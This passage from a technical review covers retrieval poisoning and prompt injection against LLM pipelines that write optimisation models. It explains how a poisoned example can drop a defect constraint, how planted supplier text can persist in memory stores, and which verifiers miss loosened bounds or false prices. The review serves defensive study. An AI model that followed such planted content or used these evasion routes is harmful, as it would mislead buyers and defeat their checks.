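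*COMPASS* (2026) arranges its templates in a graph that leads from general problem types to specialised ones. Early choices limit which constraints are plausible later, so a fault in a general template for purchasing could affect many kinds of purchasing problem.

### A stored example without a quality limit

An attack through the example store must meet two conditions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, state them for systems that answer factual questions: the system must retrieve the poisoned text, and the language model must then give the attacker's answer. For a poisoned formulation, the second condition is that the fault carries over into the new model:

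    P(success) = P(retrieval) × P(copying, given retrieval)

Suppose the store contains a problem about buying valves from several suppliers. Its description gives prices, capacities, defect rates and a limit on total defects, but its formulation is only:

    minimise    Σ_i p_i x_i
    subject to  Σ_i x_i = D
                0 ≤ x_i ≤ u_i    for every supplier i

Here p_i is supplier i's price, u_i is its capacity and D is the number of valves needed. The formulation is correct except that it lacks the quality constraint, Σ_i r_i x_i ≤ Q, where r_i is supplier i's defect rate and Q is the limit.

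The example closely resembles the purchasing problem with suppliers A, B and C, so the pipeline would probably retrieve it. If the language model followed the example exactly, it would leave out the defect limit, and the order would contain 32 expected defects instead of 25.

A filter that searched for commands would find none because the example is ordinary algebra. The example is closer to data injection than to instruction injection, but it contains no false statement about the buyer's problem. The same three lines would be correct for a buyer with no quality limit.

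An expert could still find the fault by comparing the valve formulation with its description. The attacker could prevent this by also removing the defect limit from the description, so that the two match. But the example would then no longer show a formulation that omits a stated limit, so the language model would be less likely to omit the limit from the buyer's problem.

### CodePoisonRAG

The closest experiment concerns ordinary software, not optimisation models. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) studied programming assistants that retrieve code examples before writing new code. They altered 85 correct Java and C examples so that each still did its job but contained a chosen security weakness, and they added comments claiming that the code was safe.

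The 85 examples covered ten classes of weakness, such as failing to check which files a user may read. Gadey and colleagues mixed them with 12,053 correct examples, so the poisoned ones made up 0.7% of the store. The simulated attacker could plant only one example per task and had no access to the victim's store, retriever, language model or prompt.

An attack counted as successful only if the assistant retrieved the poisoned example and then wrote code with the chosen weakness. Gadey and colleagues ran every test with and without CodeGuarder, a defence that adds relevant security advice to the prompt:

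| Language model | Successes without defence | Successes with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |

Language models also write insecure code without an attacker. When Gadey and colleagues replaced the poisoned examples with the correct originals, Code Llama still produced the chosen weakness in 25 of 85 cases. The poisoning therefore accounts for roughly 54 of the attack's 79 successes, or 64 percentage points. The attack succeeded 77 times without the false comments, so most of the effect came from the faulty code, which is the part relevant to a stored formulation with a missing constraint.

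All 85 poisoned examples reached the top three results for their intended requests, but Gadey and colleagues had paired each example with a request that described its function. Rewording the requests made almost no difference. The assistant still retrieved every example, and Code Llama copied the weakness 78 times.

The attack succeeded much less often on requests the attacker had not anticipated. On 50 tasks from a separate benchmark, the assistant retrieved a poisoned example 8 times and wrote code with the weakness in 6 of those cases. An attacker therefore needs to guess the task fairly well. That may not be difficult in purchasing, where a supplier knows what the buyer orders and companies solve similar problems every month.

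These percentages depend partly on the grader. Another language model, GLM-5.1, judged whether the code contained the weakness. When DeepSeek-Coder-V2 judged the same code from Qwen, the attack's success rate rose from 80% to 100% without the defence and from 40% to 61% with it. Gadey and colleagues used three small models to write the code and turned off the models' built-in reasoning. Larger models that reason before answering might notice more of the faults.

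### When the copied fault is a missing constraint

A buyer's description usually states the defect limit, so to copy the faulty valve example, the language model would have to ignore a written limit of 25 defects. But a programmer who asks for a function that downloads log files seldom adds that it must refuse all other files, so unsafe code does not contradict the request. The model may therefore copy missing constraints less often than missing security checks.

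Implicit constraints are probably more vulnerable. If the buyer expects an expert to infer a rule, the language model may rely mainly on a retrieved example to decide whether to include that rule in the formulation.

The attack's success probably also depends on the kind of constraint. In CodePoisonRAG, attempts to make models load stored data unsafely succeeded in only 5 of 10 cases on each of the three models. Gadey and colleagues suggest that the models often replaced the unsafe method with a safer one learned in training. A language model might similarly restore a textbook constraint, such as a depot's capacity, but not a company's own rule. In the *OPT-Engine* tests, the drop in accuracy likewise came from simple additions to textbook problems.

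Formulations are harder to check than code. The software weaknesses come from a public catalogue, so Gadey and colleagues could give the grader specific rules for recognising each one, but whether a purchasing model needs a defect limit depends on the buyer. A general checklist of common purchasing constraints could still help, much as CodeGuarder's advice did.

The copied fault does no immediate harm if the missing constraint would not bind, but a code weakness can expose the computer running the program to attack.

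The valve example has its own suppliers and prices, so it is a poor way to change a specific number in a later problem. A supplier that wanted the pipeline to record C's price as 11 would do better to use its own quote. Poisoned examples are better suited to teaching a faulty structure, such as a missing constraint or a penalty that leaves out some violations.

A direct test would give a language model the same purchasing problem with the correct valve example, with the faulty one, and with no example, and count how often the defect limit is missing from the formulation. The success rates for code make this test worth running, but its result cannot be predicted from them.

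### Poisoned passages in question-answering systems

Much of the research on retrieval poisoning concerns systems that answer factual questions, where the attacker wants the system to give a particular false answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks on 15 datasets. Five were standard collections of questions and documents, and the other ten were enlarged versions with more passages supporting the correct answers.

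Their default system used GPT-4o mini and retrieved five passages per question. These are the success rates of four attacks on Natural Questions, one of the standard collections:

| Attack | Original collection | Medium enlargement | Large enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, with knowledge of the retriever | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a language model | 88% | 50% | 20% |
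| PoisonedRAG, without knowledge of the retriever | 62% | 11% | 3% |

PoisonedRAG plants passages that support the false answer. CorruptRAG, the attack that Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed, also tries to discredit the correct one.

In the original collection, most questions had only one correct passage among the top five, which left room for poisoned ones. The retrieval scores suggest that the benchmark had about five planted texts per question, enough to fill all five places. The high success rates may therefore overstate what an attacker could do with a single passage, although Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that CorruptRAG, which uses only one, outperforms earlier attacks.

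Retrieving more passages did not reliably weaken the attacks. In the original collection, most attacks remained effective because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant. In the enlarged collections, the system retrieved more poisoned passages but also more correct ones, and most attacks did not become more successful. CorruptRAG was an exception in the medium enlargement, where it worked better as more passages were retrieved.

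Many correct examples might similarly protect a modelling pipeline, but I am not confident of this from the question-answering results alone, because in question answering a passage with the correct answer directly contradicts a false one.

Stored formulations describe different problems, so an example about buying office chairs with no quality limit doesn't conflict with an example about valves that has one. Correct examples may therefore not offset a faulty one unless they include the same kind of constraint.

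Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested ten language models, dating from early 2025 or before, and found all of them substantially vulnerable. Claude was much more resistant than the rest, especially to attacks designed to produce a particular false answer.

Newer studies give mixed evidence on whether better models solve the problem. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split each false claim between two passages, neither of which states it directly, and the language model reaches the false answer by combining them. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 84% against Grok 4 Fast, but only 46% against the much smaller Llama 2 7B.

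They conclude that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable to this attack. The models compared also differ in size, age and developer, so the comparison can't show that reasoning is the cause. The attacker could also test up to 25 versions of the attack on the target system and keep one that worked. Without this testing, success against Gemini fell to 50%. A supplier who never sees the buyer's system could not test versions this way.

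It can be hard to get a system to retrieve a planted command. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that systems never retrieved ordinary malicious text in response to natural questions across 11 document collections. When the researchers added a short prefix tuned to the embedding model, systems retrieved the text close to 100% of the time, for as little as $0.21 per target question.

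The contrast with CodePoisonRAG lies in how injected text comes to rank highly in retrieval. A command to steal a password has little in common with a question about travel expenses, so it needs help to rank highly. A faulty purchasing example may rank highly for a purchasing question without help because it is on the same topic.

### Private stores and stores that grow

A private store of examples is hard to poison. The attacker in CodePoisonRAG cannot write to it directly and must publish faulty examples in a public source and wait for the victim to import them. Gadey and colleagues also assume that nobody inspects every retrieved example by hand. A company would block this route if it stored only its own models and had an expert check them first.

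Such a check is feasible for a small store. Roy builds the store once and leaves it unchanged. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar option, where developers build the memory from a dataset before deployment. At 15 minutes per example, reviewing 500 examples would take 125 hours, or about three weeks for one person.

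*ORPilot* (2026) adds that people can inspect a retrieval store and see which examples the system used for a given formulation. This would help a reviewer trace a missing constraint to its source.

Many developers start from public data. GPT-5 wrote Roy's 500 problems and programs based on descriptions in the public dataset Text2Zinc. Roy checked that the programs compiled, but no expert confirmed that they were correct, and a program would compile even without a quality constraint. Xiao and colleagues found errors in public datasets, so a planted error would be hard to distinguish from an accidental one.

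Other stores grow automatically. *AlphaOPT* (2025) builds and refines a library of modelling advice, which it checks with a solver. It can do this without correct reference programs. According to *OptSkills* (2026), the advice comes from failed attempts at training problems. *OptiSkill* (2026) also turns past experience into reusable modelling skills.

*From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) describes Agora-Opt, a system that saves a problem, its formulation and its code once the code has passed execution checks. A purchasing model without its defect limit would normally pass these checks. Agora-Opt also saves successful repairs for later use. If one repair cleared an error by removing a genuine constraint, the system might suggest the same repair again.

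Comparing the objective value with a known correct answer catches more errors than checking that the code runs, but a company seldom has that answer for a new problem.

An outsider could therefore poison an automatic store without direct access to it. Suppose supplier A's quote in March contains a false sentence that leads the pipeline to drop the defect limit. The code runs, and the system saves the formulation. In April, a colleague buys a different part, and the pipeline retrieves the March formulation as an example. The quote is no longer in the prompt, so a filter on incoming documents would find nothing wrong. An honest mistake in March could spread the same way.

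This route has experimental as well as theoretical support. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, agents that retrieved past problems and solutions from memory were highly vulnerable to poisoned entries. However, the agents were not modelling pipelines, and the attacker could write to the memory directly, whereas in the March example the false sentence must first get past the language model and anyone who reviews the plan.

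Keeping a store private therefore protects it well only if the company also controls what enters it. That control matters even more if the company uses stored models to check new ones, as Opt-Verifier does with standard models, because a faulty reference could keep the check from catching the fault it caused. A pipeline could still learn from past work if a person compared each new formulation's constraints with the buyer's approved requirements before storing it.

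## Experiments with planted instructions in agents that use solvers or simulators

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they planted text in a problem description and examined the linear or integer program a language model then wrote. Such an experiment could easily be missed, because the subject falls between optimisation and computer security.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a neighbouring field. It reviews 38 studies of ways to specify, check and enforce rules for AI agents, calls adversarial testing of the whole process "systematically absent", and suggests trying prompt injection on the language models that write the formal specifications. This is only indirect evidence about modelling pipelines, because the survey covers planning and logic languages, not LPs or MILPs. The review also missed 11 relevant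 papers that the team found when it repeated part of its search.

Planning languages differ from those used for linear and integer programs, but language models seem to make similar errors in both, even without injected text. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o wrote valid planning problems 96.1% of the time but correct ones only 24.8%.

The most closely related experiments each cover part of the attack. Two place a safety check between an agent and a simulated power grid, one hides instructions in data tables, and one lets a seller influence an assistant's recommendations.

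### A power-grid agent with a safety check

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, tested an agent that controls a simulated power grid. Each episode starts with some lines already overloaded, and the agent has eight steps to fix them. At each step the language model, Qwen3-14B, reads the state of the grid and proposes a change to one of its settings. A separate program tries the change on a copy of the simulation and admits it only if it passes three tests:

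1. The command and its numbers are within the permitted range.
2. No line that was within its limit becomes overloaded.
3. No overloaded line gets worse by more than 5%, or by more than a tiny fixed amount.

If a proposal fails, the language model can make another, up to three per step. The check lets the agent repair the grid gradually. In 21 episodes without an attacker, the agent fixed the grid every time with this check and only once without it. When the check accepted only changes that fixed everything at once, the agent never succeeded.

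The simulated attacker has far more power than a supplier. It can rewrite the developer's instructions and add text to everything the agent reads throughout the episode, but it cannot alter the simulator or the check. The first of three families of attack uses text impersonating an operator to push the agent towards an extreme setting, the second adds a false statement that all readings are normal, and the third adds instructions to stall by making changes too small to help. The third has two versions, one of which arrives through a retrieved document.

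Zhou and colleagues ran each of the four versions of the attack five times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 60 episodes. They counted an attack as successful if the grid ended up worse than with no intervention, or if the system reported a recovery while lines were still overloaded. No attack succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of 0 to 6% for the success rate if the episodes are independent. If the five repeats of each attack in each scenario were bound to end the same way, there would be only 12 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 24%.

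The check works because it ignores the language model's reasoning and tests only the effect of each change. The rejection rate rose sharply under prompt injection, so the language model evidently followed at least some of the planted instructions. However, the paper reports no attacks on an agent without the check, so it is unclear how many attacks the check prevented.

The result is also weak evidence about stalling. An agent that does nothing leaves the grid as bad as it would have been with no intervention, so an attack that stopped the agent from acting at all would not count as a success. The paper measures recovery separately but gives no recovery rate for the 60 attack episodes.

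None of the three tests measures cost. A change that used an expensive generator when a cheap one would do could pass all of them, and it would not meet the definition of a successful attack. In the purchasing problem, a similar check using the buyer's true limits would reject the plan with 32 expected defects. It would accept the plan based on a false price for supplier C, because that plan breaks no limit, although it costs the buyer an extra 1,000.

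Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows why a check should test each constraint separately. In 120 cases, the attacker made one overloaded line worse while keeping the total overload within normal bounds. For example, two overloads of 10 might become 19 and 0.1, so the total falls from 20 to 19.1 even though one line's overload nearly doubles. A check on the total accepted 43 of these changes, a check for newly overloaded lines alone accepted 11, and the full check accepted none.

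### TwinGridShield

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tested a similar check on a standard model grid with 14 locations, five generators and 20 lines. The check simulates each command and blocks it if it would cut off part of the grid, overload a line, exceed a generator's limits or disconnect too many customers.

Although the paper is about prompt injection, Rafy did not attack a language model. A random program proposed the commands and chose an unsafe one with a probability of 84% under attack. The program proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 attacked trials, and Rafy passed the same proposals through four systems:

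| System | Unsafe commands released |
|---|---|
| No check | 421 |
| Check of the command's format | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The format check stopped none of the unsafe commands because they were all valid, just as a purchasing model without its defect limit is still a valid LP. The filter screened for obvious signs of injection, so it missed disguised instructions and those in a retrieved procedure.

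The zero is less impressive than it looks. Rafy used the same grid model to decide which commands were unsafe and to block them, and he points out that the result therefore confirms only that the program follows its own rules. His more useful experiment gave the check incorrect data. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that it then accepted:

| Error in the check's data | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
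|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand, too high or too low at random | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| True line limits lower than the recorded ones | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

Random errors in demand partly cancel out, but the errors in line limits all make the grid look safer than it is. An attacker's false numbers would also all err in one direction, so the second row is a better guide to bound loosening. If planted text raises the defect limit to 28 in both the formulation and the data used to check the plan, a plan with 28 defects will pass the check.

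Rafy also states that such a check cannot determine whether an operator's objective is legitimate. Like the check in *SiLR*, it would not detect changes to the objective's weights.

### Instructions hidden in data tables

Feng and Pan (2025), in *StruPhantom*, attacked language models through the tables they read. They inserted instructions at random positions in a public dataset of 891 Titanic passengers, then asked agents to process the file. Each instruction was meant to make the agent recommend an unrelated website, write a specified sentence or run an unrelated calculation. Feng and Pan wrote the first versions by hand, then improved them with an automated search.

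They tested two designs. In one, the agent queries the table as a programmer would, and the results go to the language model. In the other, the system retrieves the rows most similar in meaning to the question and puts them in the prompt. These are the success rates of the improved attacks for two of the goals:

| Language model | Website, queried table | Website, retrieved rows | Calculation, queried table | Calculation, retrieved rows |
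|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.5% | 93.8% | 6.3% | 37.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25.0% | 43.8% | 9.5% | 24.6% |
| GLM-4 | 50.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen-turbo | 89.6% | 94.4% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Agents that queried the table were usually more resistant, perhaps because a query often returns only the requested columns and omits the planted text. OptiMUS's separate data files offer similar protection. But querying gave Qwen-turbo almost no protection. Feng and Pan developed the attacks using Qwen-turbo, which may explain why its rates are so high.

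The attacks also worked on other file types. Averaged over the agents tested, the website attack succeeded 70% of the time in Excel files, 60% in XML and 63% in JSON.

All four language models are well out of date, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The attacker's goals also differ greatly from a supplier's. Feng and Pan counted an attack as successful when the attacker's content appeared in the reply, and did not measure whether the agent's analysis of the passengers changed. A user would probably notice a strange website in a report about the Titanic more easily than one wrong number.

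### A seller's text and the buyer's decision

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* studies an attacker whose motives are closer to a supplier's. In its main experiment, an assistant helps a user choose among three options, such as products or travel plans. The seller of one option can write text that the assistant reads alongside the facts about that option, but cannot change those facts or see the user's private information.

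The planted text contains general instructions to keep the seller's option at the centre of the discussion, connect it to the user's needs, and offer help with the next steps. The assistant supplies the personal details itself because it has legitimate access to them.

The assistant was GPT-5, and six other language model set-ups played the users, one of them also based on GPT-5. The researchers compared neutral text with the full attack in three simulated environments, using 144 tasks for each combination of environment and user. These are the averages across the six simulated users:

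| Environment | Assistant recommended the seller's option | User chose the seller's option |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 42.9% → 99.8% | 9.5% → 86.9% |
| TGL | 47.5% → 95.6% | 15.9% → 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% → 73.5% | 27.0% → 60.6% |

The attack increased the seller's share in all 18 combinations, by 28.5 to 88.2 percentage points. It was less effective when the option was more expensive and lower in quality than its rivals, but some users still chose the option.

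Recommendations were most effective when they linked the option to the user's needs. With GPT-5 as the user in PARE, keeping attention on the option led 43.8% of users to choose it. Adding a link to the user's needs raised this to 79.9%, while adding offers of help instead lowered it to 34.0%. Making the recommendations longer without the link to the user's needs made little difference. Users rejected every recommendation that described the wrong configuration for their needs.

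In a separate test with 25 tasks and longer conversations, the provider wanted the user to do something, such as attend an event or take on unpaid work. The assistant supported the provider's goal in 92% of conversations under attack and 32% otherwise. Users gave full approval in six conversations (24%) under attack and two (8%) otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance.

The paper warns that simulated users may not behave like real people. The options in its experiments never conflicted with the user's core requirements, and it did not test defences.

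A solver would block the simplest version of this attack. The seller's text left the facts unchanged, and a solver given the same prices and limits would return the same plan no matter how favorably the text described supplier A. To change the plan, the text would have to change the formulation, for example by getting the language model to add a minimum order from A.

But the language model often also explains the plan to the buyer. An altered plan might be harder to question if it came with reasons based on the buyer's priorities. I think this is a realistic concern, though these experiments did not test it.

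### Four definitions of success

The success rates are not comparable, because each study counts a different event:

| Study | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Harm that would not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | The agent's instructions and observations | The grid ends up worse than with no intervention, or the system falsely reports recovery | A costly plan, or no progress |
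| Rafy | The proposed commands, through a random stand-in | The check releases an unsafe command | A safe but costly command |
| Feng and Pan | Cells in a table | The attacker's content appears in the reply | A wrong analysis |
| *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* | Text about one option | The simulated user chooses that option | Worse advice that the user rejects |

A supplier who got the pipeline to record C's price as 11 would score zero under the first two definitions. The score under the third would depend on whether the false price appeared in the reply, and the score under the fourth on whether the buyer approved the order.

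### Measures for a direct test

A direct test would run the same purchasing problem through a pipeline many times with an honest quote and many times with a tampered one. It would need at least five measures.

The **share of models altered** is the share of formulations with the attacker's intended change, minus the share with the same error when the quote is honest. Comparing optimal values would miss some of these changes, as it did in the benchmark tests. For vehicle-routing models, *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (2026) proposes a test called "constraint injection", which checks that a formulation accepts a plan known to be feasible and rejects plans that each break one constraint.

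For the purchasing problem, the test plan should only just exceed the defect limit. An order of 301 units from A, 600 from B and 99 from C has 25.03 expected defects and meets every other constraint. If a formulation accepts this order, its defect limit has been removed or loosened. A plan with 32 defects would reveal a deleted limit but not one raised to 28. Prices need a separate test, such as calculating the cost of a fixed plan. The correct plan should cost 11,000, but it costs 10,700 if the formulation sets C's price at 11.

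An altered formulation that crashes or has no feasible plan is of little use to a supplier. The test should record the solver's status after any automatic repairs and report the share of altered formulations that still solve.

For the purchasing problem, researchers could measure the change in the plan by counting the units that move from one supplier to another. Deleting the defect limit moves 300 units, and the false price for C moves 600. For a MILP, researchers would also need to solve the correct model several times, since a solver may return different plans that are almost equally good.

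**True loss to the owner.** The test should recalculate the plan's cost at the true prices and count any broken limits. Cost alone would be misleading, because deleting the defect limit lowers the plan's cost by 600. If each defect above the limit costs the buyer 200 in repairs and delays, the seven extra defects cost 1,400, and the buyer loses 800 after subtracting the saving. If nobody can price a broken rule, such as a nurse's rest period, the test should report the number of violations separately.

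To measure the share of attacks that reviewers notice, an experiment should show them what the pipeline would normally give them, including its explanation of the plan. They should also review unaltered plans, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every attack.

An attack's success rate can vary widely depending on which of these measures is used. Suppose that planted text alters 200 formulations in 1,000 runs. Of these, 160 still solve, 100 give a different plan, and reviewers miss 60 of those. The success rate could then be 20%, 16%, 10% or 6%.

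Showing that an attack almost never works would also require more than 60 runs. Even with no successes, it takes about 380 independent runs to bring the upper end of the 95% interval for the success rate down to 1%.

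## Experiments on detecting altered models

A solver reports "optimal" for a purchasing model with or without its defect limit, so any check has to examine the formulation itself. Several research groups have built tools that do this. Their experiments used mistakes that language models made by accident or that researchers inserted into finished formulations, and none involved injected text.

### What the optimal value misses

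The simplest check compares a formulation's optimal value with a known correct value. In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much this check misses. They made 12,831 small edits to reference models and used exact calculations to find which edits changed the plans a model permits or how it ranks them.

| Edit | Edits that changed the problem | Share missed by comparing optimal values |
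|---|---|---|
| Constraint deleted | 2,619 | 53.5% |
| Limit tightened | 2,330 | 36.5% |
| Inequality reversed | 2,420 | 13.2% |
| Whole-number requirement removed | 1,240 | 63.6% |
| Coefficient changed | 2,172 | 62.7% |

The check misses any deleted constraint that was not binding. An attacker who wants to change the current plan would usually need an edit that also changes the optimal value, so the check should miss fewer deliberate attacks than random edits.

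### Language models as auditors

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, used language models to audit finished work without a reference answer. Their system receives the problem description, the written formulation and the solver code. A coordinating agent sends each case to specialist agents, and a fixed procedure then merges and ranks their findings. The specialists cover four families of error:

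| Family | Types of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 18 | A wrong sign reverses the goal |
| Variable | 18 | A count of whole items becomes a continuous quantity |
| Constraint | 31 | "Exactly two" becomes "at most two" |
| Implementation | 16 | The code omits a constraint that the formulation contains |

A deleted defect limit would be a constraint error if it were missing from the formulation, and an implementation error if it were missing only from the code.

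Li and colleagues compared OptArgus with a single call to the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which received the same list of errors. On 484 correct models that experts had checked, OptArgus reported at least one error in 14.7% of cases and the single call in 51.7%. They then inserted one error at a time to make 1,266 altered models. The first error that OptArgus listed belonged to the right family in 76.7% of cases and was exactly the right type in 40.3%. For the single call, these figures were 72.3% and 33.9%. In this second test, a tool that noticed a problem but put it in the wrong family would get no credit.

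The last test used 6,292 outputs that 13 language models had produced for the same 484 problems. Experts labelled the errors in each output. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported errors that are real) with recall (the share of real errors that the tool reports). A perfect score is 1.

| Error | Outputs with this error | Single call | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|---|
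| Any | | 0.521 | 0.617 |
| Objective | 92 | 0.404 | 0.541 |
| Variable | 1,126 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Constraint | 571 | 0.504 | 0.579 |
| Implementation | 675 | 0.294 | 0.431 |

If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.579 would mean that OptArgus found 58% of the constraint errors and 42% of its reports of such errors were false. The main results combine deleted constraints with loosened bounds, and wrong prices with other objective errors, so they don't show which form of tampering is easiest to detect. The false-alarm rate on correct models is also a single figure for all four families.

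At that rate, most alarms would be false if tampering is rare. If 10 of a company's 1,000 formulations had been altered and the rest were correct, OptArgus would raise about 146 false alarms and at most 10 true ones. Staff who saw mostly false alarms would probably stop reading them carefully. OptArgus might do better with a newer language model.

*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates the model back into words. One agent works out from the problem description what kind of standard problem it is and which constraints to expect. Another summarises the finished formulation in the same terms, and a third compares the two. Two other agents explain the solver's plan in plain language and look for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than enters it. With GPT-4o mini, the method raised accuracy on IndustryOR from 24% to 45%.

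Liu and colleagues also tested the checks on 30 correct models and 270 copies in which they had randomly deleted or rewritten variables and constraints. They report precision of 83% to 93%, depending on the check and the difficulty of the problem. A tool that rejected every model would have a precision of 90%, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. Each difficulty level had only 10 correct models that a check could wrongly reject, so a precision of 83% would mean that the check caught at most about 50 of the 90 altered ones. But the paper describes recall as high, so the reported "precision" may actually be overall accuracy.

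In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to score how well a program fits its problem description. To show why this might be needed, they asked a language model to reconsider its own work on IndustryOR up to three times. It corrected 66.7% of programs that had crashed or had no feasible solution, but only 21.4% of those that ran and solved the wrong problem.

The scoring model was trained on pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong. Some of the wrong programs were made by altering correct ones. On three benchmarks, the model gave a randomly chosen correct program a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 74% to 83% of the time. GPT-4.1 Nano, which wrote the programs, did so 60% to 70% of the time. Using the scores to guide a search for better formulations raised accuracy on IndustryOR from 47.6% to 64.3%.

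However, Zhou and colleagues sorted the training programs by whether they reached the correct optimal value. A program that omitted a non-binding constraint could therefore have been labelled correct, which would teach the scoring model to accept such omissions.

### Changing a number and solving again

ReLoop, a system that Lian, Sun and colleagues published in 2026, tests the program by changing a parameter, solving the model again and comparing the two objective values. If changing a constraint's limit has no effect on the objective value, the constraint may be missing.

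In the purchasing problem, the test would give these results:

| Formulation | Change | Cost before | Cost after | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Defect limit from 25 to 20 | 11,000 | 11,667 | Constraint present |
| Without the defect limit | Defect limit from 25 to 20 | 10,400 | 10,400 | Constraint missing |
| Correct | A's cap from 600 to 500 | 11,000 | 11,000 | Constraint missing (wrong) |
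| Correct | A's cap from 600 to 250 | 11,000 | 11,200 | Constraint present |
| Defect limit recorded as 28 | Defect limit from 28 to 23 | 10,600 | 11,267 | Constraint present |

The third row is a false alarm. A's cap is in the formulation, but A supplies only 300 units, so lowering the cap to 500 does not change the plan. Lowering it to 250 does change the plan, and the test correctly finds that the cap is present. Larger changes make the test more reliable, but one that is too large can leave no feasible plan.

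In the last row, a loosened bound passes the test because the cost still responds to changes in the limit as it should, even though the original limit was too high. A false price would also pass. If the pipeline had recorded C's price as 11, raising it to 12 would increase the cost from 10,500 to 10,800, as expected. The test therefore mainly detects deletion.

### Comparing a formulation with its code

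ORSMT checks whether the code implements the written formulation. It uses a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a program that receives logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. It puts the formulation and the model built by the code into the same exact form, then searches for:

- a plan that the code permits and the formulation forbids
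- a plan that the formulation permits and the code forbids
- two plans that the formulation and the code rank differently

If the code lacked the defect limit, the search could return an order of 600 units from A and 400 from B, which has 32 expected defects. If the code priced C at 11 instead of 14, the search could return two plans, the correct one and one with 500 units each from A and C. The correct plan costs 11,000 in the formulation and 10,700 in the code, while the other costs 12,000 and 10,500, so the correct plan is cheaper in the formulation but not in the code.

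If the SMT solver proves that no such plans exist, the two models are equivalent, but only for the data used in the comparison. Suppose the code lacks A's cap of 600. Even if A and C supplied the whole order, the defect limit would allow at most 500 units from A, so the missing cap doesn't change which plans are possible, and ORSMT would classify the models as equivalent. To find the omission, the company would have to run the comparison again after the data had changed enough for the cap to matter.

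Zhang and colleagues ran ORSMT on the outputs of six language models for 3,034 benchmark problems. The models were from Qwen2.5, an older open family, and had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Of the 18,204 outputs, 7,867 had code that matched the written formulation and 1,905 had code that did not. The others could not be compared, often because the code had crashed or part of the output was missing. Mismatches were less common in larger models, falling from 33.2% of outputs for the smallest to 3.4% for the largest.

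In 1,114 of the mismatched outputs, the code allowed plans that the formulation ruled out, as it would if a constraint had been deleted or loosened. ReLoop returned a verdict on 1,109 of these and passed 1,090, or 98%.

The 1,090 passes came from ReLoop's execution check, not its parameter test, which changes a number and solves again, so the result does not show that the parameter test misses 98% of deleted constraints. Zhang and colleagues also counted a miss whenever the code disagreed with the written formulation, while ReLoop tests whether the code behaves sensibly for the problem. If a language model wrote an unnecessary constraint in the formulation and left it out of the code, ReLoop could be right to pass the code, but Zhang and colleagues would still count a miss.

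In some cases, though, the mismatch is clearly a fault. In an IndustryOR problem about making toys, the formulation required at least as many planes as boats, but the code required at least as many boats as planes. Both had the same best plan, 89 trains and no planes or boats, with a profit of 623. ReLoop marked the program as verified with full confidence.

ReLoop's parameter test returned a result for only 803 of the 18,204 outputs. Of these, 375 had code that did not match the formulation, and the test flagged 324 of them (86%). At most 428 had matching code, and the test flagged 369 of those (at least 86%). A flag was therefore almost no help in telling whether the code matched the formulation. Some of the 369 flags may still have been correct, because a formulation and its code can match while both lack a constraint that the description requires.

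Opt-Verifier caught more of the mismatches but rejected many more outputs overall. Its structure check flagged 87% of the mismatched outputs and 58% of the matched ones, and its solution check flagged 7,001 of the 7,867 matched outputs. Only 3,279 matched outputs lacked the correct optimal value, so at least 3,722 of the 7,001 had it. In one case, Opt-Verifier rejected a way of assigning building companies to stores at a total cost of 34 and proposed an alternative that it also priced at 34, but whose costs added up to 37.

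ORSMT is fast on small models. Within ten seconds, it decided 94.6% of the problems, but only 4 of the 14 with at least 1,000 constraints. A hospital roster with 24,900 rest constraints would be much larger. To check a single constraint faster in a large model, Zhang and colleagues ignore the parts of the model that share no variables with that constraint, directly or through other constraints.

ORSMT can also rebuild the code from the formulation or the formulation from the code. With this and other repairs, the share of outputs whose code matched the formulation rose from 43.2% to 88.2%. But only 40.2% of outputs both matched and had the correct optimal value, so more than half of the matching outputs still gave a wrong answer.

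### Errors shared by a program and its checks

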